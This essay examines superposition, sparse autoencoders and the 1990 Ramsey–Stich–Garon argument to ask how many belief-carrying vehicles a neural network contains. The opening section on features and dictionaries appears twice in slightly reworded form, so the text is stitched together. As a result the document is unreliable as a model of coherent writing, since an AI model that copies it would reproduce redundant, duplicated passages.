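# Superposition and the Individuation of Representational Vehicles in Neural Networks

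## Vehicles, contents, features and dictionaries

The individuation of representational vehicles is the problem of saying which internal states of a system carry meaning, how many there are, and where one stops and the next begins. It is an old problem in the philosophy of mind, where it mostly concerns brains, and it has become a practical one for artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting many internal weights. Researchers look inside trained networks to find out what they represent, and some of them hope to detect a model whose outputs contradict what it internally represents as true. To do that, they need to identify something inside the model to compare the outputs with.

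### Two senses of "feature"

A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the state or structure inside the system that does the representing. The content is what it represents, which may be an object, a property, or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. In a written sentence, the ink is the vehicle and the meaning is the content. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different marks with the same content, while the mark "bank" has one content in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about money. The number of vehicles can therefore differ from the number of contents.

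Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of trained networks, mostly talk about "features" instead, and they use the word for both vehicles and contents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes means part of a model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes Olah and colleagues using it both ways in a single 2020 paper on image classifiers. They write that features "are connected by weights", meaning parts of the network, but also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", meaning properties of the dog. Researchers also use the word loosely for parts of a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, entries in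 a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit as things called features.

From here on, "feature" means a direction in a network's activation space (explained below) that someone takes to represent one property of the input. That property is the feature's content. The words "takes to represent" are there because you can find a vehicle without knowing what it represents. An activation that rises when the input shows a cat might represent cats, cat-shaped things or furry animals in general. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that taking a network apart could in principle help identify its vehicles, but maintains that someone still has to explain what fixes their content.

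### Activation vectors and superposition

A network processes an input in stages, called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector, and in many layers each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, passes 768 numbers from layer to layer for each word or word fragment. Interpretability researchers usually think of such a list as a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

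Most of them assume that a network represents a property by shifting that point along a fixed direction. If $w_1$ is the direction for "is written in French" and $w_2$ the direction for "mentions a dog", a French text about a dog gives an activation vector close to $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the strengths of the two features. One reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results.

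Researchers had earlier hoped for a simpler scheme, with a single neuron for each property, but this mostly failed. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Some neurons in vision models, for example, respond to both poetry and dice. According to the post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, but the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent.

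Superposition is the leading explanation. The idea is that the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. The readout for one feature then picks up a false signal, called interference, from any overlapping feature that is also active. The network can tolerate this as long as only a few features are active at once and it has some way of discarding small false signals. (How many features a layer can hold on these terms is a mathematical question of its own.)

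Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Take three features whose directions lie at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The second and third readouts are interference, since neither of those features is active. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero, corrects the readouts to 1, 0 and 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the recovery is exact at any strength, provided only one feature is active.

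When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866). The readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the cut-off only the two active features remain, at half their true strength. But (0.5, 0.866) is itself a valid direction of length 1. An analyst whose list of directions includes it would describe the state as one feature at full strength, while an analyst with only the original three would describe it as two. Both descriptions add up to the same vector, so the same state counts as one feature or two depending on the list of directions.

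If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the sum is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. No method of reading can tell these two cases apart, because the information is lost. When only two features are active, by contrast, the analyst has full access to the state, but it still doesn't contain the count.

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), and both neurons now respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so each feature can be read out without interference, and there are still only two features in two dimensions.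 Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without reference to neurons. On their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single procedure can still read each of them back to within a stated tolerance.

The post on polysemanticity adds cases in which a neuron's mixing of variables is useful for the computation. A small network can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by computing the squares of $x + y$ and $x - y$, because $xy$ is a quarter of the difference between them. Someone who tests this network by varying $x$ and $y$ separately will find neurons that respond to both and may suspect superposition, although the problem has exactly two dimensions. The post gives no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and says that superposition probably causes much of the polysemanticity people observe. That position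 seems fair, since superposition is a hypothesis about directions that nobody can see directly, and observing polysemantic neurons does not establish it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features don't line up with neurons, researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the first network's activation vectors. The SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. Each entry is a latent. Shi and colleagues reasonably prefer "latent" to "feature" because researchers dispute whether the entries match the network's features.

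An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and gives every latent a strength, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds everything up to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and the two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average, here for directions of length 1:

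$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active latents, which pushes the SAE towards reconstructing each activation vector from as few latents as possible. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Newer designs control sparsity differently, some by fixing how many latents may be active, but they still trade reconstruction accuracy against sparsity.

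In the earlier example of three features in the plane, with every active feature at strength 1, a dictionary with the three original directions can reproduce the state (0.5, 0.866) exactly, and so can one with (0.5, 0.866) as a fourth entry. But the penalty is $2\lambda$ when two of the original latents are active and $\lambda$ when only the combined latent is. So if the dictionary has an entry to spare, the loss is lower when that entry is the combined latent, whatever the network itself does with the two properties.

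*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the same effect with coloured shapes. In its example, a network has six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one per feature, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary has room for nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and describes the blue square with one. The larger dictionary is sparser, so it scores better, even though the network has only six features.

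The opposite error is to assume that any property readable from a layer has its own vehicle there. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a network with a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors, could predict "red" perfectly by adding up the activations of the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, but Olah doesn't think such a network has a "red" feature.

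Dictionary size is only one of the choices left to the analyst, and Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates the others. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They used activations from the middle layer, because they expected to find abstract features there. They set the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ to 5, and wrote that other values might well have been better. One of the resulting latents responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, though the SAE was trained only on text. The number of latents was not a reliable measure of how many features the layer has. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary never became active over a sample of ten million tokens (words or word fragments). With all three dictionaries, the reconstructions accounted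 for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third that may or may not hold further features.

The remaining choices are the training data and the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values. An SAE trained on only one kind of text will use its latents to represent the distinctions that matter in that text. The seed also makes some difference, though it should make none. Dictionaries trained on the same model can therefore disagree, and how much they disagree is an empirical question.

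### Beliefs as separate states

How we count vehicles matters to many theories of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept a broadly representational picture, on which, in the central cases, to believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites is to have an internal representation with that content, stored in memory and ready for use. The entry gives the example of a robot that stores a sentence of machine code meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks what water consists of, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it. Philosophers say that the robot "tokens" the sentence, as a printer produces a token of the letter A each time it prints one.

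Discrete tokening requires that a believer of *p* have a separable state that means *p* and has effects of its own. The robot easily meets this requirement, since an engineer could delete the water sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's "propositional modularity", the target of a well-known argument from 1990, is a closely related claim.

The representational picture alone doesn't require this much. Some philosophers think that the mind's representations are more like maps than sentences. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and from the oasis. The map represents all these facts, but no part of it represents just one of them. Nor does a sentence-based theory need one sentence for every belief. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody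 supposes that each of these beliefs has its own entry in memory. The usual answer is that only the first belief is explicit, and the believer can quickly derive the rest. So discrete tokening is most plausible as a claim about explicit beliefs.

Other philosophers would drop the requirement. Dispositionalists hold that to believe *p* is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, as though *p* were true. On their view, an alien who lived among us as a tax lawyer would have beliefs about tax deadlines whatever was inside its head. If they're right, the number of vehicles in a network has little bearing on what it believes, though it matters a good deal on views that tie belief to internal states.

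Beliefs can be occurrent or standing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. The belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. It is a standing belief when she still has it but is thinking about something else.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. Occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, which exist only while the network processes an input, and standing ones in the weights, which persist from one input to the next. An SAE trained on activations is therefore a tool for finding occurrent states. Its latents persist after training, but they describe passing states of the network. Some methods decompose the weights themselves, but Shi and colleagues put their largest demonstrations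 at about a hundred million parameters, far fewer than in the language models that have open SAE collections. If most of a network's beliefs are standing beliefs, most of the evidence so far comes from activations rather than from the weights that would hold those beliefs, and is indirect at best.

### Whose list is it?

A list of vehicles may belong to the network or depend on the choices of whoever drew it up. It belongs to the network only if the network has what Leask and colleagues call "canonical" units, a set that is unique (there is only one), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller ones). If a trained network has canonical units, dictionaries are better or worse attempts to find them, and when two dictionaries disagree, at least one is wrong. If it has none, a statement such as "this layer has a separate vehicle for *p*" is decomposition-relative,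 meaning that it is true given one dictionary and false given another that fits the activations equally well.

Williams and colleagues think researchers have assumed the first answer without arguing for it. Biologists study cells, organs and whole ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and a network might likewise have several good decompositions for different purposes. An engineer who wants to control a model's outputs can easily accept this, but I expect it to be harder for defenders of discrete tokening, since whether a system believes *p* isn't supposed to vary with the value of $\lambda$.

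## Vehicles, contents, features and dictionaries

Individuating representational vehicles means determining which internal states of a system carry meaning, how many there are, and where one stops and the next begins. Philosophers of mind have long discussed this problem, mostly in relation to brains. It now also matters in practice for artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Researchers look inside trained networks to find out what they represent, and some hope to detect when a model's outputs contradict what it internally represents as true. To do that, they need to identify something inside the model to compare the outputs with.

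### Two senses of "feature"

A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the state or structure inside the system that does the representing. The content is what it represents, which can be an object, a property, or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. In a written sentence, the ink on the page is the vehicle and the meaning is the content. The number of vehicles can differ from the number of contents. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different marks with the same content, while the mark "bank" has one content in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about money.

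Interpretability researchers mostly talk about "features" rather than vehicles and contents, and they use the word for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes means part of a model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes a 2020 paper on image classifiers in which Olah and colleagues use both senses. They write that features "are connected by weights", which means features are inside the network, but they also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features belong to the dog. Even when the word refers to something inside the network, it can mean a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability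 Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes.

From here on, "feature" has the inside sense, meaning a direction in the space of a layer's possible states that someone takes to represent one property of the input. The property is the feature's content. The words "takes to" are needed because finding a vehicle doesn't establish what it represents. If activation along a direction rises when the input shows a cat, the direction might represent cats, cat-shaped things, or furry animals in general. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) allows that taking a network apart could in principle help to identify its vehicles, but maintains that someone still has to explain what determines their content.

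### Activation vectors and superposition

A network processes an input in stages, or layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, and in many layers each number is the output of a single neuron. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, carries 768 numbers from layer to layer for each word or word fragment. Interpretability researchers usually think of such a list as a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

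Most of them assume that a network represents a property by shifting that point along a fixed direction. Suppose $w_1$ is the direction for "is written in French" and $w_2$ the direction for "mentions a dog". A French text that mentions a dog then gives an activation vector close to $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the strengths of the two features. A feature is read back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results.

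Researchers had earlier hoped for a simpler scheme, with a single neuron for each property, but this mostly failed. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Some neurons in vision models, for example, respond to both poetry and dice. According to the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, but the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent.

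Superposition is the leading explanation. The idea is that the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. The readout for one feature then picks up interference, a false signal from any overlapping feature that is also active. The network can tolerate this as long as only a few features are active at once and it has some way of discarding small false signals. (How many features a layer can hold on these terms is a mathematical question of its own.)

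Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Take three features whose directions lie at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The second and third readouts are interference, since neither of those features is active. The ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, turns every negative number into zero, which leaves the correct readouts of 1, 0 and 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the recovery is exact at any strength, provided only one feature is active.

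When the first two features are active together, each at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866). The readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the cut-off both active features show up, though at half their true strength. But (0.5, 0.866) also has length 1, so it could itself be a feature direction. An analyst whose list of directions includes it would describe the state as one feature at full strength, while an analyst with only the original three would describe it as two features. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct because they add up to the same vector.

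If all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the sum is (0, 0), the same vector as when nothing is active. No method of reading can tell those two cases apart, because the information is lost. With two active features, the analyst has full access to the state, but the state still doesn't contain the count.

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a neuron to themselves. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), so both neurons now respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, each feature can be read out without interference, and there are only two features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore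 define superposition without reference to neurons. On their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single procedure can still read each of them back to within a stated tolerance.

The post on polysemanticity adds cases in which mixing variables is useful for the computation. A small network can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by computing the squares of $x + y$ and $x - y$ and taking a quarter of their difference. Someone who varies $x$ and $y$ separately will find neurons that respond to both and may suspect superposition, although the problem has exactly two dimensions. The post acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and says superposition probably does cause a good deal of what people observe. Still, observing polysemantic neurons does not by itself establish superposition, which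 is a hypothesis about directions that nobody can see directly.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features don't line up with neurons, researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activation vectors of the network being studied. The SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because it is disputed whether the entries match the network's features.

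An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and gives every latent a strength, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds everything up to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and the two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average, here for directions of length 1:

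$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active latents, which pushes the SAE towards reconstructing each activation vector with as few of them as possible. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. Newer designs control sparsity differently, some by fixing how many latents may be active, but the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity is the same.

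In the earlier example of three features in the plane, suppose that every active feature has strength 1. A dictionary with the three original directions can reproduce the state (0.5, 0.866) exactly, and so can a dictionary with (0.5, 0.866) as a fourth entry. The penalty is $2\lambda$ if two of the original latents are active and $\lambda$ if only the fourth is. So if the dictionary has a spare entry, the loss favours the combined latent, whatever the network itself does with the two properties.

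Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the same effect with a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the larger dictionary, even though the network has only six features by stipulation.

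The opposite error is to assume that a property has its own vehicle in a layer because it can be read from that layer. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a network that has a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors, could predict "red" perfectly from that network by adding up the activations of the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, but Olah doesn't think the network has a "red" feature.

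Besides dictionary size, the analyst makes other choices, such as which layer to study and what sparsity coefficient to use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there. They set the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ to 5, and wrote that other values might well have been better. One latent they found responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and also in images, though the SAE had trained only on text. But the size of the dictionary did not show how many features the layer has. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary never became active over a sample of ten million tokens (words or word fragments). The reconstructions accounted for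 at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, and the remainder, up to about a third, may or may not hold further features.

Training data also matters. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues on a task in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two named people a sentence should end with. SAEs trained on text from that task did better on causal tests than SAEs trained on general text, though they had also received more tuning. The random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values, also makes some difference to what the SAE finds in a network, though it ought to make none. How much dictionaries trained on the same model disagree is an empirical question.

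### Beliefs as separate states

How we count vehicles matters to many theories of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes a broadly representational view that, according to the entry, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept. On this view, in the central cases, to believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites is to have an internal representation with that content, stored in memory and ready for use. The entry gives the example of a robot that stores a sentence of machine code meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks what water consists of, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it. Philosophers say that the robot "tokens" the sentence, as a printer produces a token of the letter A each time it prints one.

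Discrete tokening is the requirement that anyone who believes *p* has a separable state that means *p* and has its own effects. The robot easily meets this requirement, since an engineer could delete the water sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's "propositional modularity" (1990) is a closely related claim.

The representational picture alone doesn't require discrete tokening. Some philosophers think that mental representations are more like maps than sentences. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and from the oasis. The map represents all these facts, but no part of it represents only one of them. A sentence-based theory doesn't need a separate sentence for every belief either. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it isn't plausible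 that each of these beliefs has its own entry in memory. The usual answer is that only the first belief is explicit, and the believer can quickly derive the rest. So discrete tokening is most plausible as a claim about explicit beliefs.

Other philosophers would drop the requirement. Dispositionalists hold that to believe *p* is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, as though *p* were true. On their view, an alien who settled in the United States and lived as a tax lawyer and football fan would have beliefs about tax deadlines whatever was inside its head. The number of vehicles in a network has little bearing on what it believes if dispositionalists are right, but a good deal if belief depends on internal states.

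Beliefs can also be occurrent or standing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. The belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. When she is thinking about something else, she still has the belief, but as a standing one.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the distinction between occurrent and standing attitudes to neural networks. Occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, which exist only while the network processes an input, and standing ones in the weights, which persist from one input to the next. An SAE trained on activations therefore finds occurrent states. Methods that split up the weights exist, but according to Shi and colleagues they have been demonstrated on models of up to about a hundred million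 parameters, much smaller than the language models for which open SAE collections are available. If most of a network's beliefs are standing beliefs, most of the evidence about them so far is indirect, because it comes from activations rather than weights.

### Whose list is it?

The question is whether the network itself determines the list of vehicles or whether the list depends on the choices of whoever drew it up. The first answer requires the network to have what Leask and colleagues call "canonical" units. A set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, nothing is missing from it, and none of its members breaks down into smaller ones. If a trained network has canonical units, then dictionaries are better or worse attempts to find them, and where two dictionaries disagree, at least one is wrong. If it has none, then a statement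 such as "this layer has a separate vehicle for *p*" may be decomposition-relative, meaning that it is true given one dictionary and false given another that fits the activations equally well.

Williams and colleagues think that researchers have often assumed, without argument, that there is a single correct decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and a network might likewise have several good decompositions for different purposes. This view suits an engineer who wants to control a model's outputs better than it suits a defender of discrete tokening, because whether a system believes *p* should not vary with the value of $\lambda$.

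The way later layers use the state might settle how many vehicles it contains. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, on whose work *The Concept of Representation in ML* draws, emphasizes the consumers of a representation, the later processes that use it. In the three-feature example, a later neuron that reads along (0.5, 0.866) and ignores anything up to 0.5 responds when the first two features are active together but not when either is active alone, so it treats the pair as a unit. But a neuron that reads along (1, 0.577) gives 1 when the first feature is active, with or without the second, so it treats the first feature as separate. One network could contain both neurons, so later use may not give a single count.

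## The 1990 argument that distributed networks hold no separate beliefs

Philosophers were arguing about whether neural networks contain separable beliefs long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder, and they kept returning to an argument from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. "Connectionism" was then the usual name for modelling the mind with neural networks, and "folk psychology" is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Eliminativism about beliefs is the claim that beliefs, like witches, do not exist.

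The thesis is that if networks of a certain kind are the right account of human memory, then eliminativism is true. The three philosophers don't argue that the networks are the right account, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell. A reader who is certain that people have beliefs can accept the thesis and conclude that the networks are the wrong account.

Because their thesis is conditional, Ramsey, Stich and Garon also have a quick answer to critics who doubted that their tiny examples would scale up to thousands of propositions. If the networks can't scale, the "if" part is false and the conditional still holds, though it would then be of little interest. The scaling worry is weaker now, since language models answer questions about far more than a few thousand facts. When the question is whether a language model itself has beliefs, the argument doesn't need to assume that human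 memory works the same way.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues claim that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, are semantically interpretable, and help cause other beliefs and behaviour.

Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He couldn't have held this belief without knowing about cars and refrigerators, but given that background he can gain or lose it alone. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this can't be strictly right. In her version, if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. The claim still holds if it means that Henry can lose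 a small cluster of beliefs while keeping all the others.

Semantic interpretability means that beliefs have content and that psychological generalizations rely on that content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Folk psychology therefore treats people who share a belief as a real psychological kind, about whom one can make lawlike predictions.

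The causal part is the most troublesome. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he may have inferred this from the hotel belief, the train belief or both, and there is normally a fact of the matter about which. One belief can lead to a conclusion while another plays no part, even if the second would have led to the same conclusion.

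Many older models of memory have all three properties. In a semantic network, a kind of diagram psychologists used in the 1970s, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts involved. The modeller can delete one node and leave the rest, and can check whether a particular memory search reached the node for "cats have paws".

### Networks A and B

The argument concerns networks that meet three conditions. Their weights store information in a widely distributed way, their individual hidden units (those between input and output) don't stand for anything in particular, and their builders offer them as theories of cognition itself, rather than as accounts of how a brain might implement some other theory.

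Ramsey and colleagues illustrated their argument with Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on sixteen propositions, ten true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false, such as "Fish have fleas". A string of sixteen zeros and ones encodes each proposition, with the first eight digits for the animal and the last eight for the property. They trained the network by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to a unit's input, for a total of 73 adjustable numbers.

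The trained network also gave the right answers to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. Its makers mention this to show that such networks can generalize. The result also makes it harder to think of the weights as a list with one entry per proposition, because nobody had entered those two.

The network uses many weights and several hidden units to produce each answer, and each weight helps encode many propositions. No part of the network represents only "Dogs have fur". Ramsey, Stich and Garon therefore conclude that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in producing an answer.

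Network B had the same design as Network A and was trained on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two trained networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the extra belief. Ramsey and colleagues add that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur and share nothing else that a connectionist could describe. Folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as belonging to one kind, but on this account they don't form a kind in connectionist terms.

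The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights would also have different weights throughout, so widespread differences don't show that adding a fact requires widespread changes. Here, adding one doesn't require them. The property half of the code starts with two zeros in all sixteen original propositions, but with two ones for "eggs". Two input units are therefore off for everything Network A learned, and changing the weights that lead out of them can't alter any of its sixteen answers. Someone could set the four weights from one of these units, one to each hidden unit, so that "Fish have eggs" gives every hidden unit the same total input as "Dogs have fur" does. The output would then be above 0.9. Changing four numbers out of 73 adds the belief, and changing them back deletes it,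 much as Henry forgets about the keys.

The same four weights would also affect the answers to "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs", so they carry something about eggs in general rather than a whole proposition. The trick works only because the code for eggs uses input units that nothing else used, and the other sixteen propositions can't be separated this way. A defender of the 1990 argument could fairly say that the part that can be separated isn't distributed.

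Network A is also an odd test case for Clouseau's problem, because it takes in one proposition and puts out one number without any belief leading to another. This lack of inference is part of the reason it makes no sense to ask which stored belief the network used. In a network that reaches a conclusion through intermediate steps, one can at least ask which intermediate states occurred.

### A hidden code, activation patterns and dispositions

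Critics told Ramsey and colleagues that their networks might store propositions discretely after all, and proposed three places where the discrete states might be.

The weights of Network A might store each belief separately in a code that casual inspection misses. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone reading the raw memory couldn't say where the sentence is. Yet a person who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out such a code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They reply only that the critic has to show that such a code is likely.

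A more specific proposal is that the belief is the pattern of activation across the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), which define a point in four-dimensional space. Other propositions give other points. The objection is that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things you weren't thinking about. A network has at most one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while it is processing that input.

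Egan thinks this requirement is too strict, because many standing beliefs are also dispositions in theories that posit sentence-like storage. This is a good point about derived beliefs, but it doesn't help with explicit ones, such as a belief about where the car keys are, which are stored separately according to a sentence-based theory.

The remaining proposal is that a belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby, and Network A is likewise disposed to produce the "Dogs have fur" pattern whatever it is doing at the moment. Dispositions do last. But Ramsey and colleagues object that they aren't separately active, since one set of weights underlies all of them. If Clouseau's memory were a network of this kind, nothing would correspond to his train disposition working on Tuesday while his hotel disposition sat idle.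 The objection depends on the dispositions really being inseparable, which for larger networks is an empirical claim. (Researchers have since tried to change single stored facts in language models.)

### The critics of the 1990s

Egan mainly criticises an intermediate step in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that if no discrete part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition can't play a causal role. This follows only if a representation has to be a discrete part to have effects, and Egan says they never argue for that. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure behind it has no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin by the late 1950s. But her general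 point, that something can be discrete in one science without a discrete counterpart in a lower-level science, doesn't depend on it.

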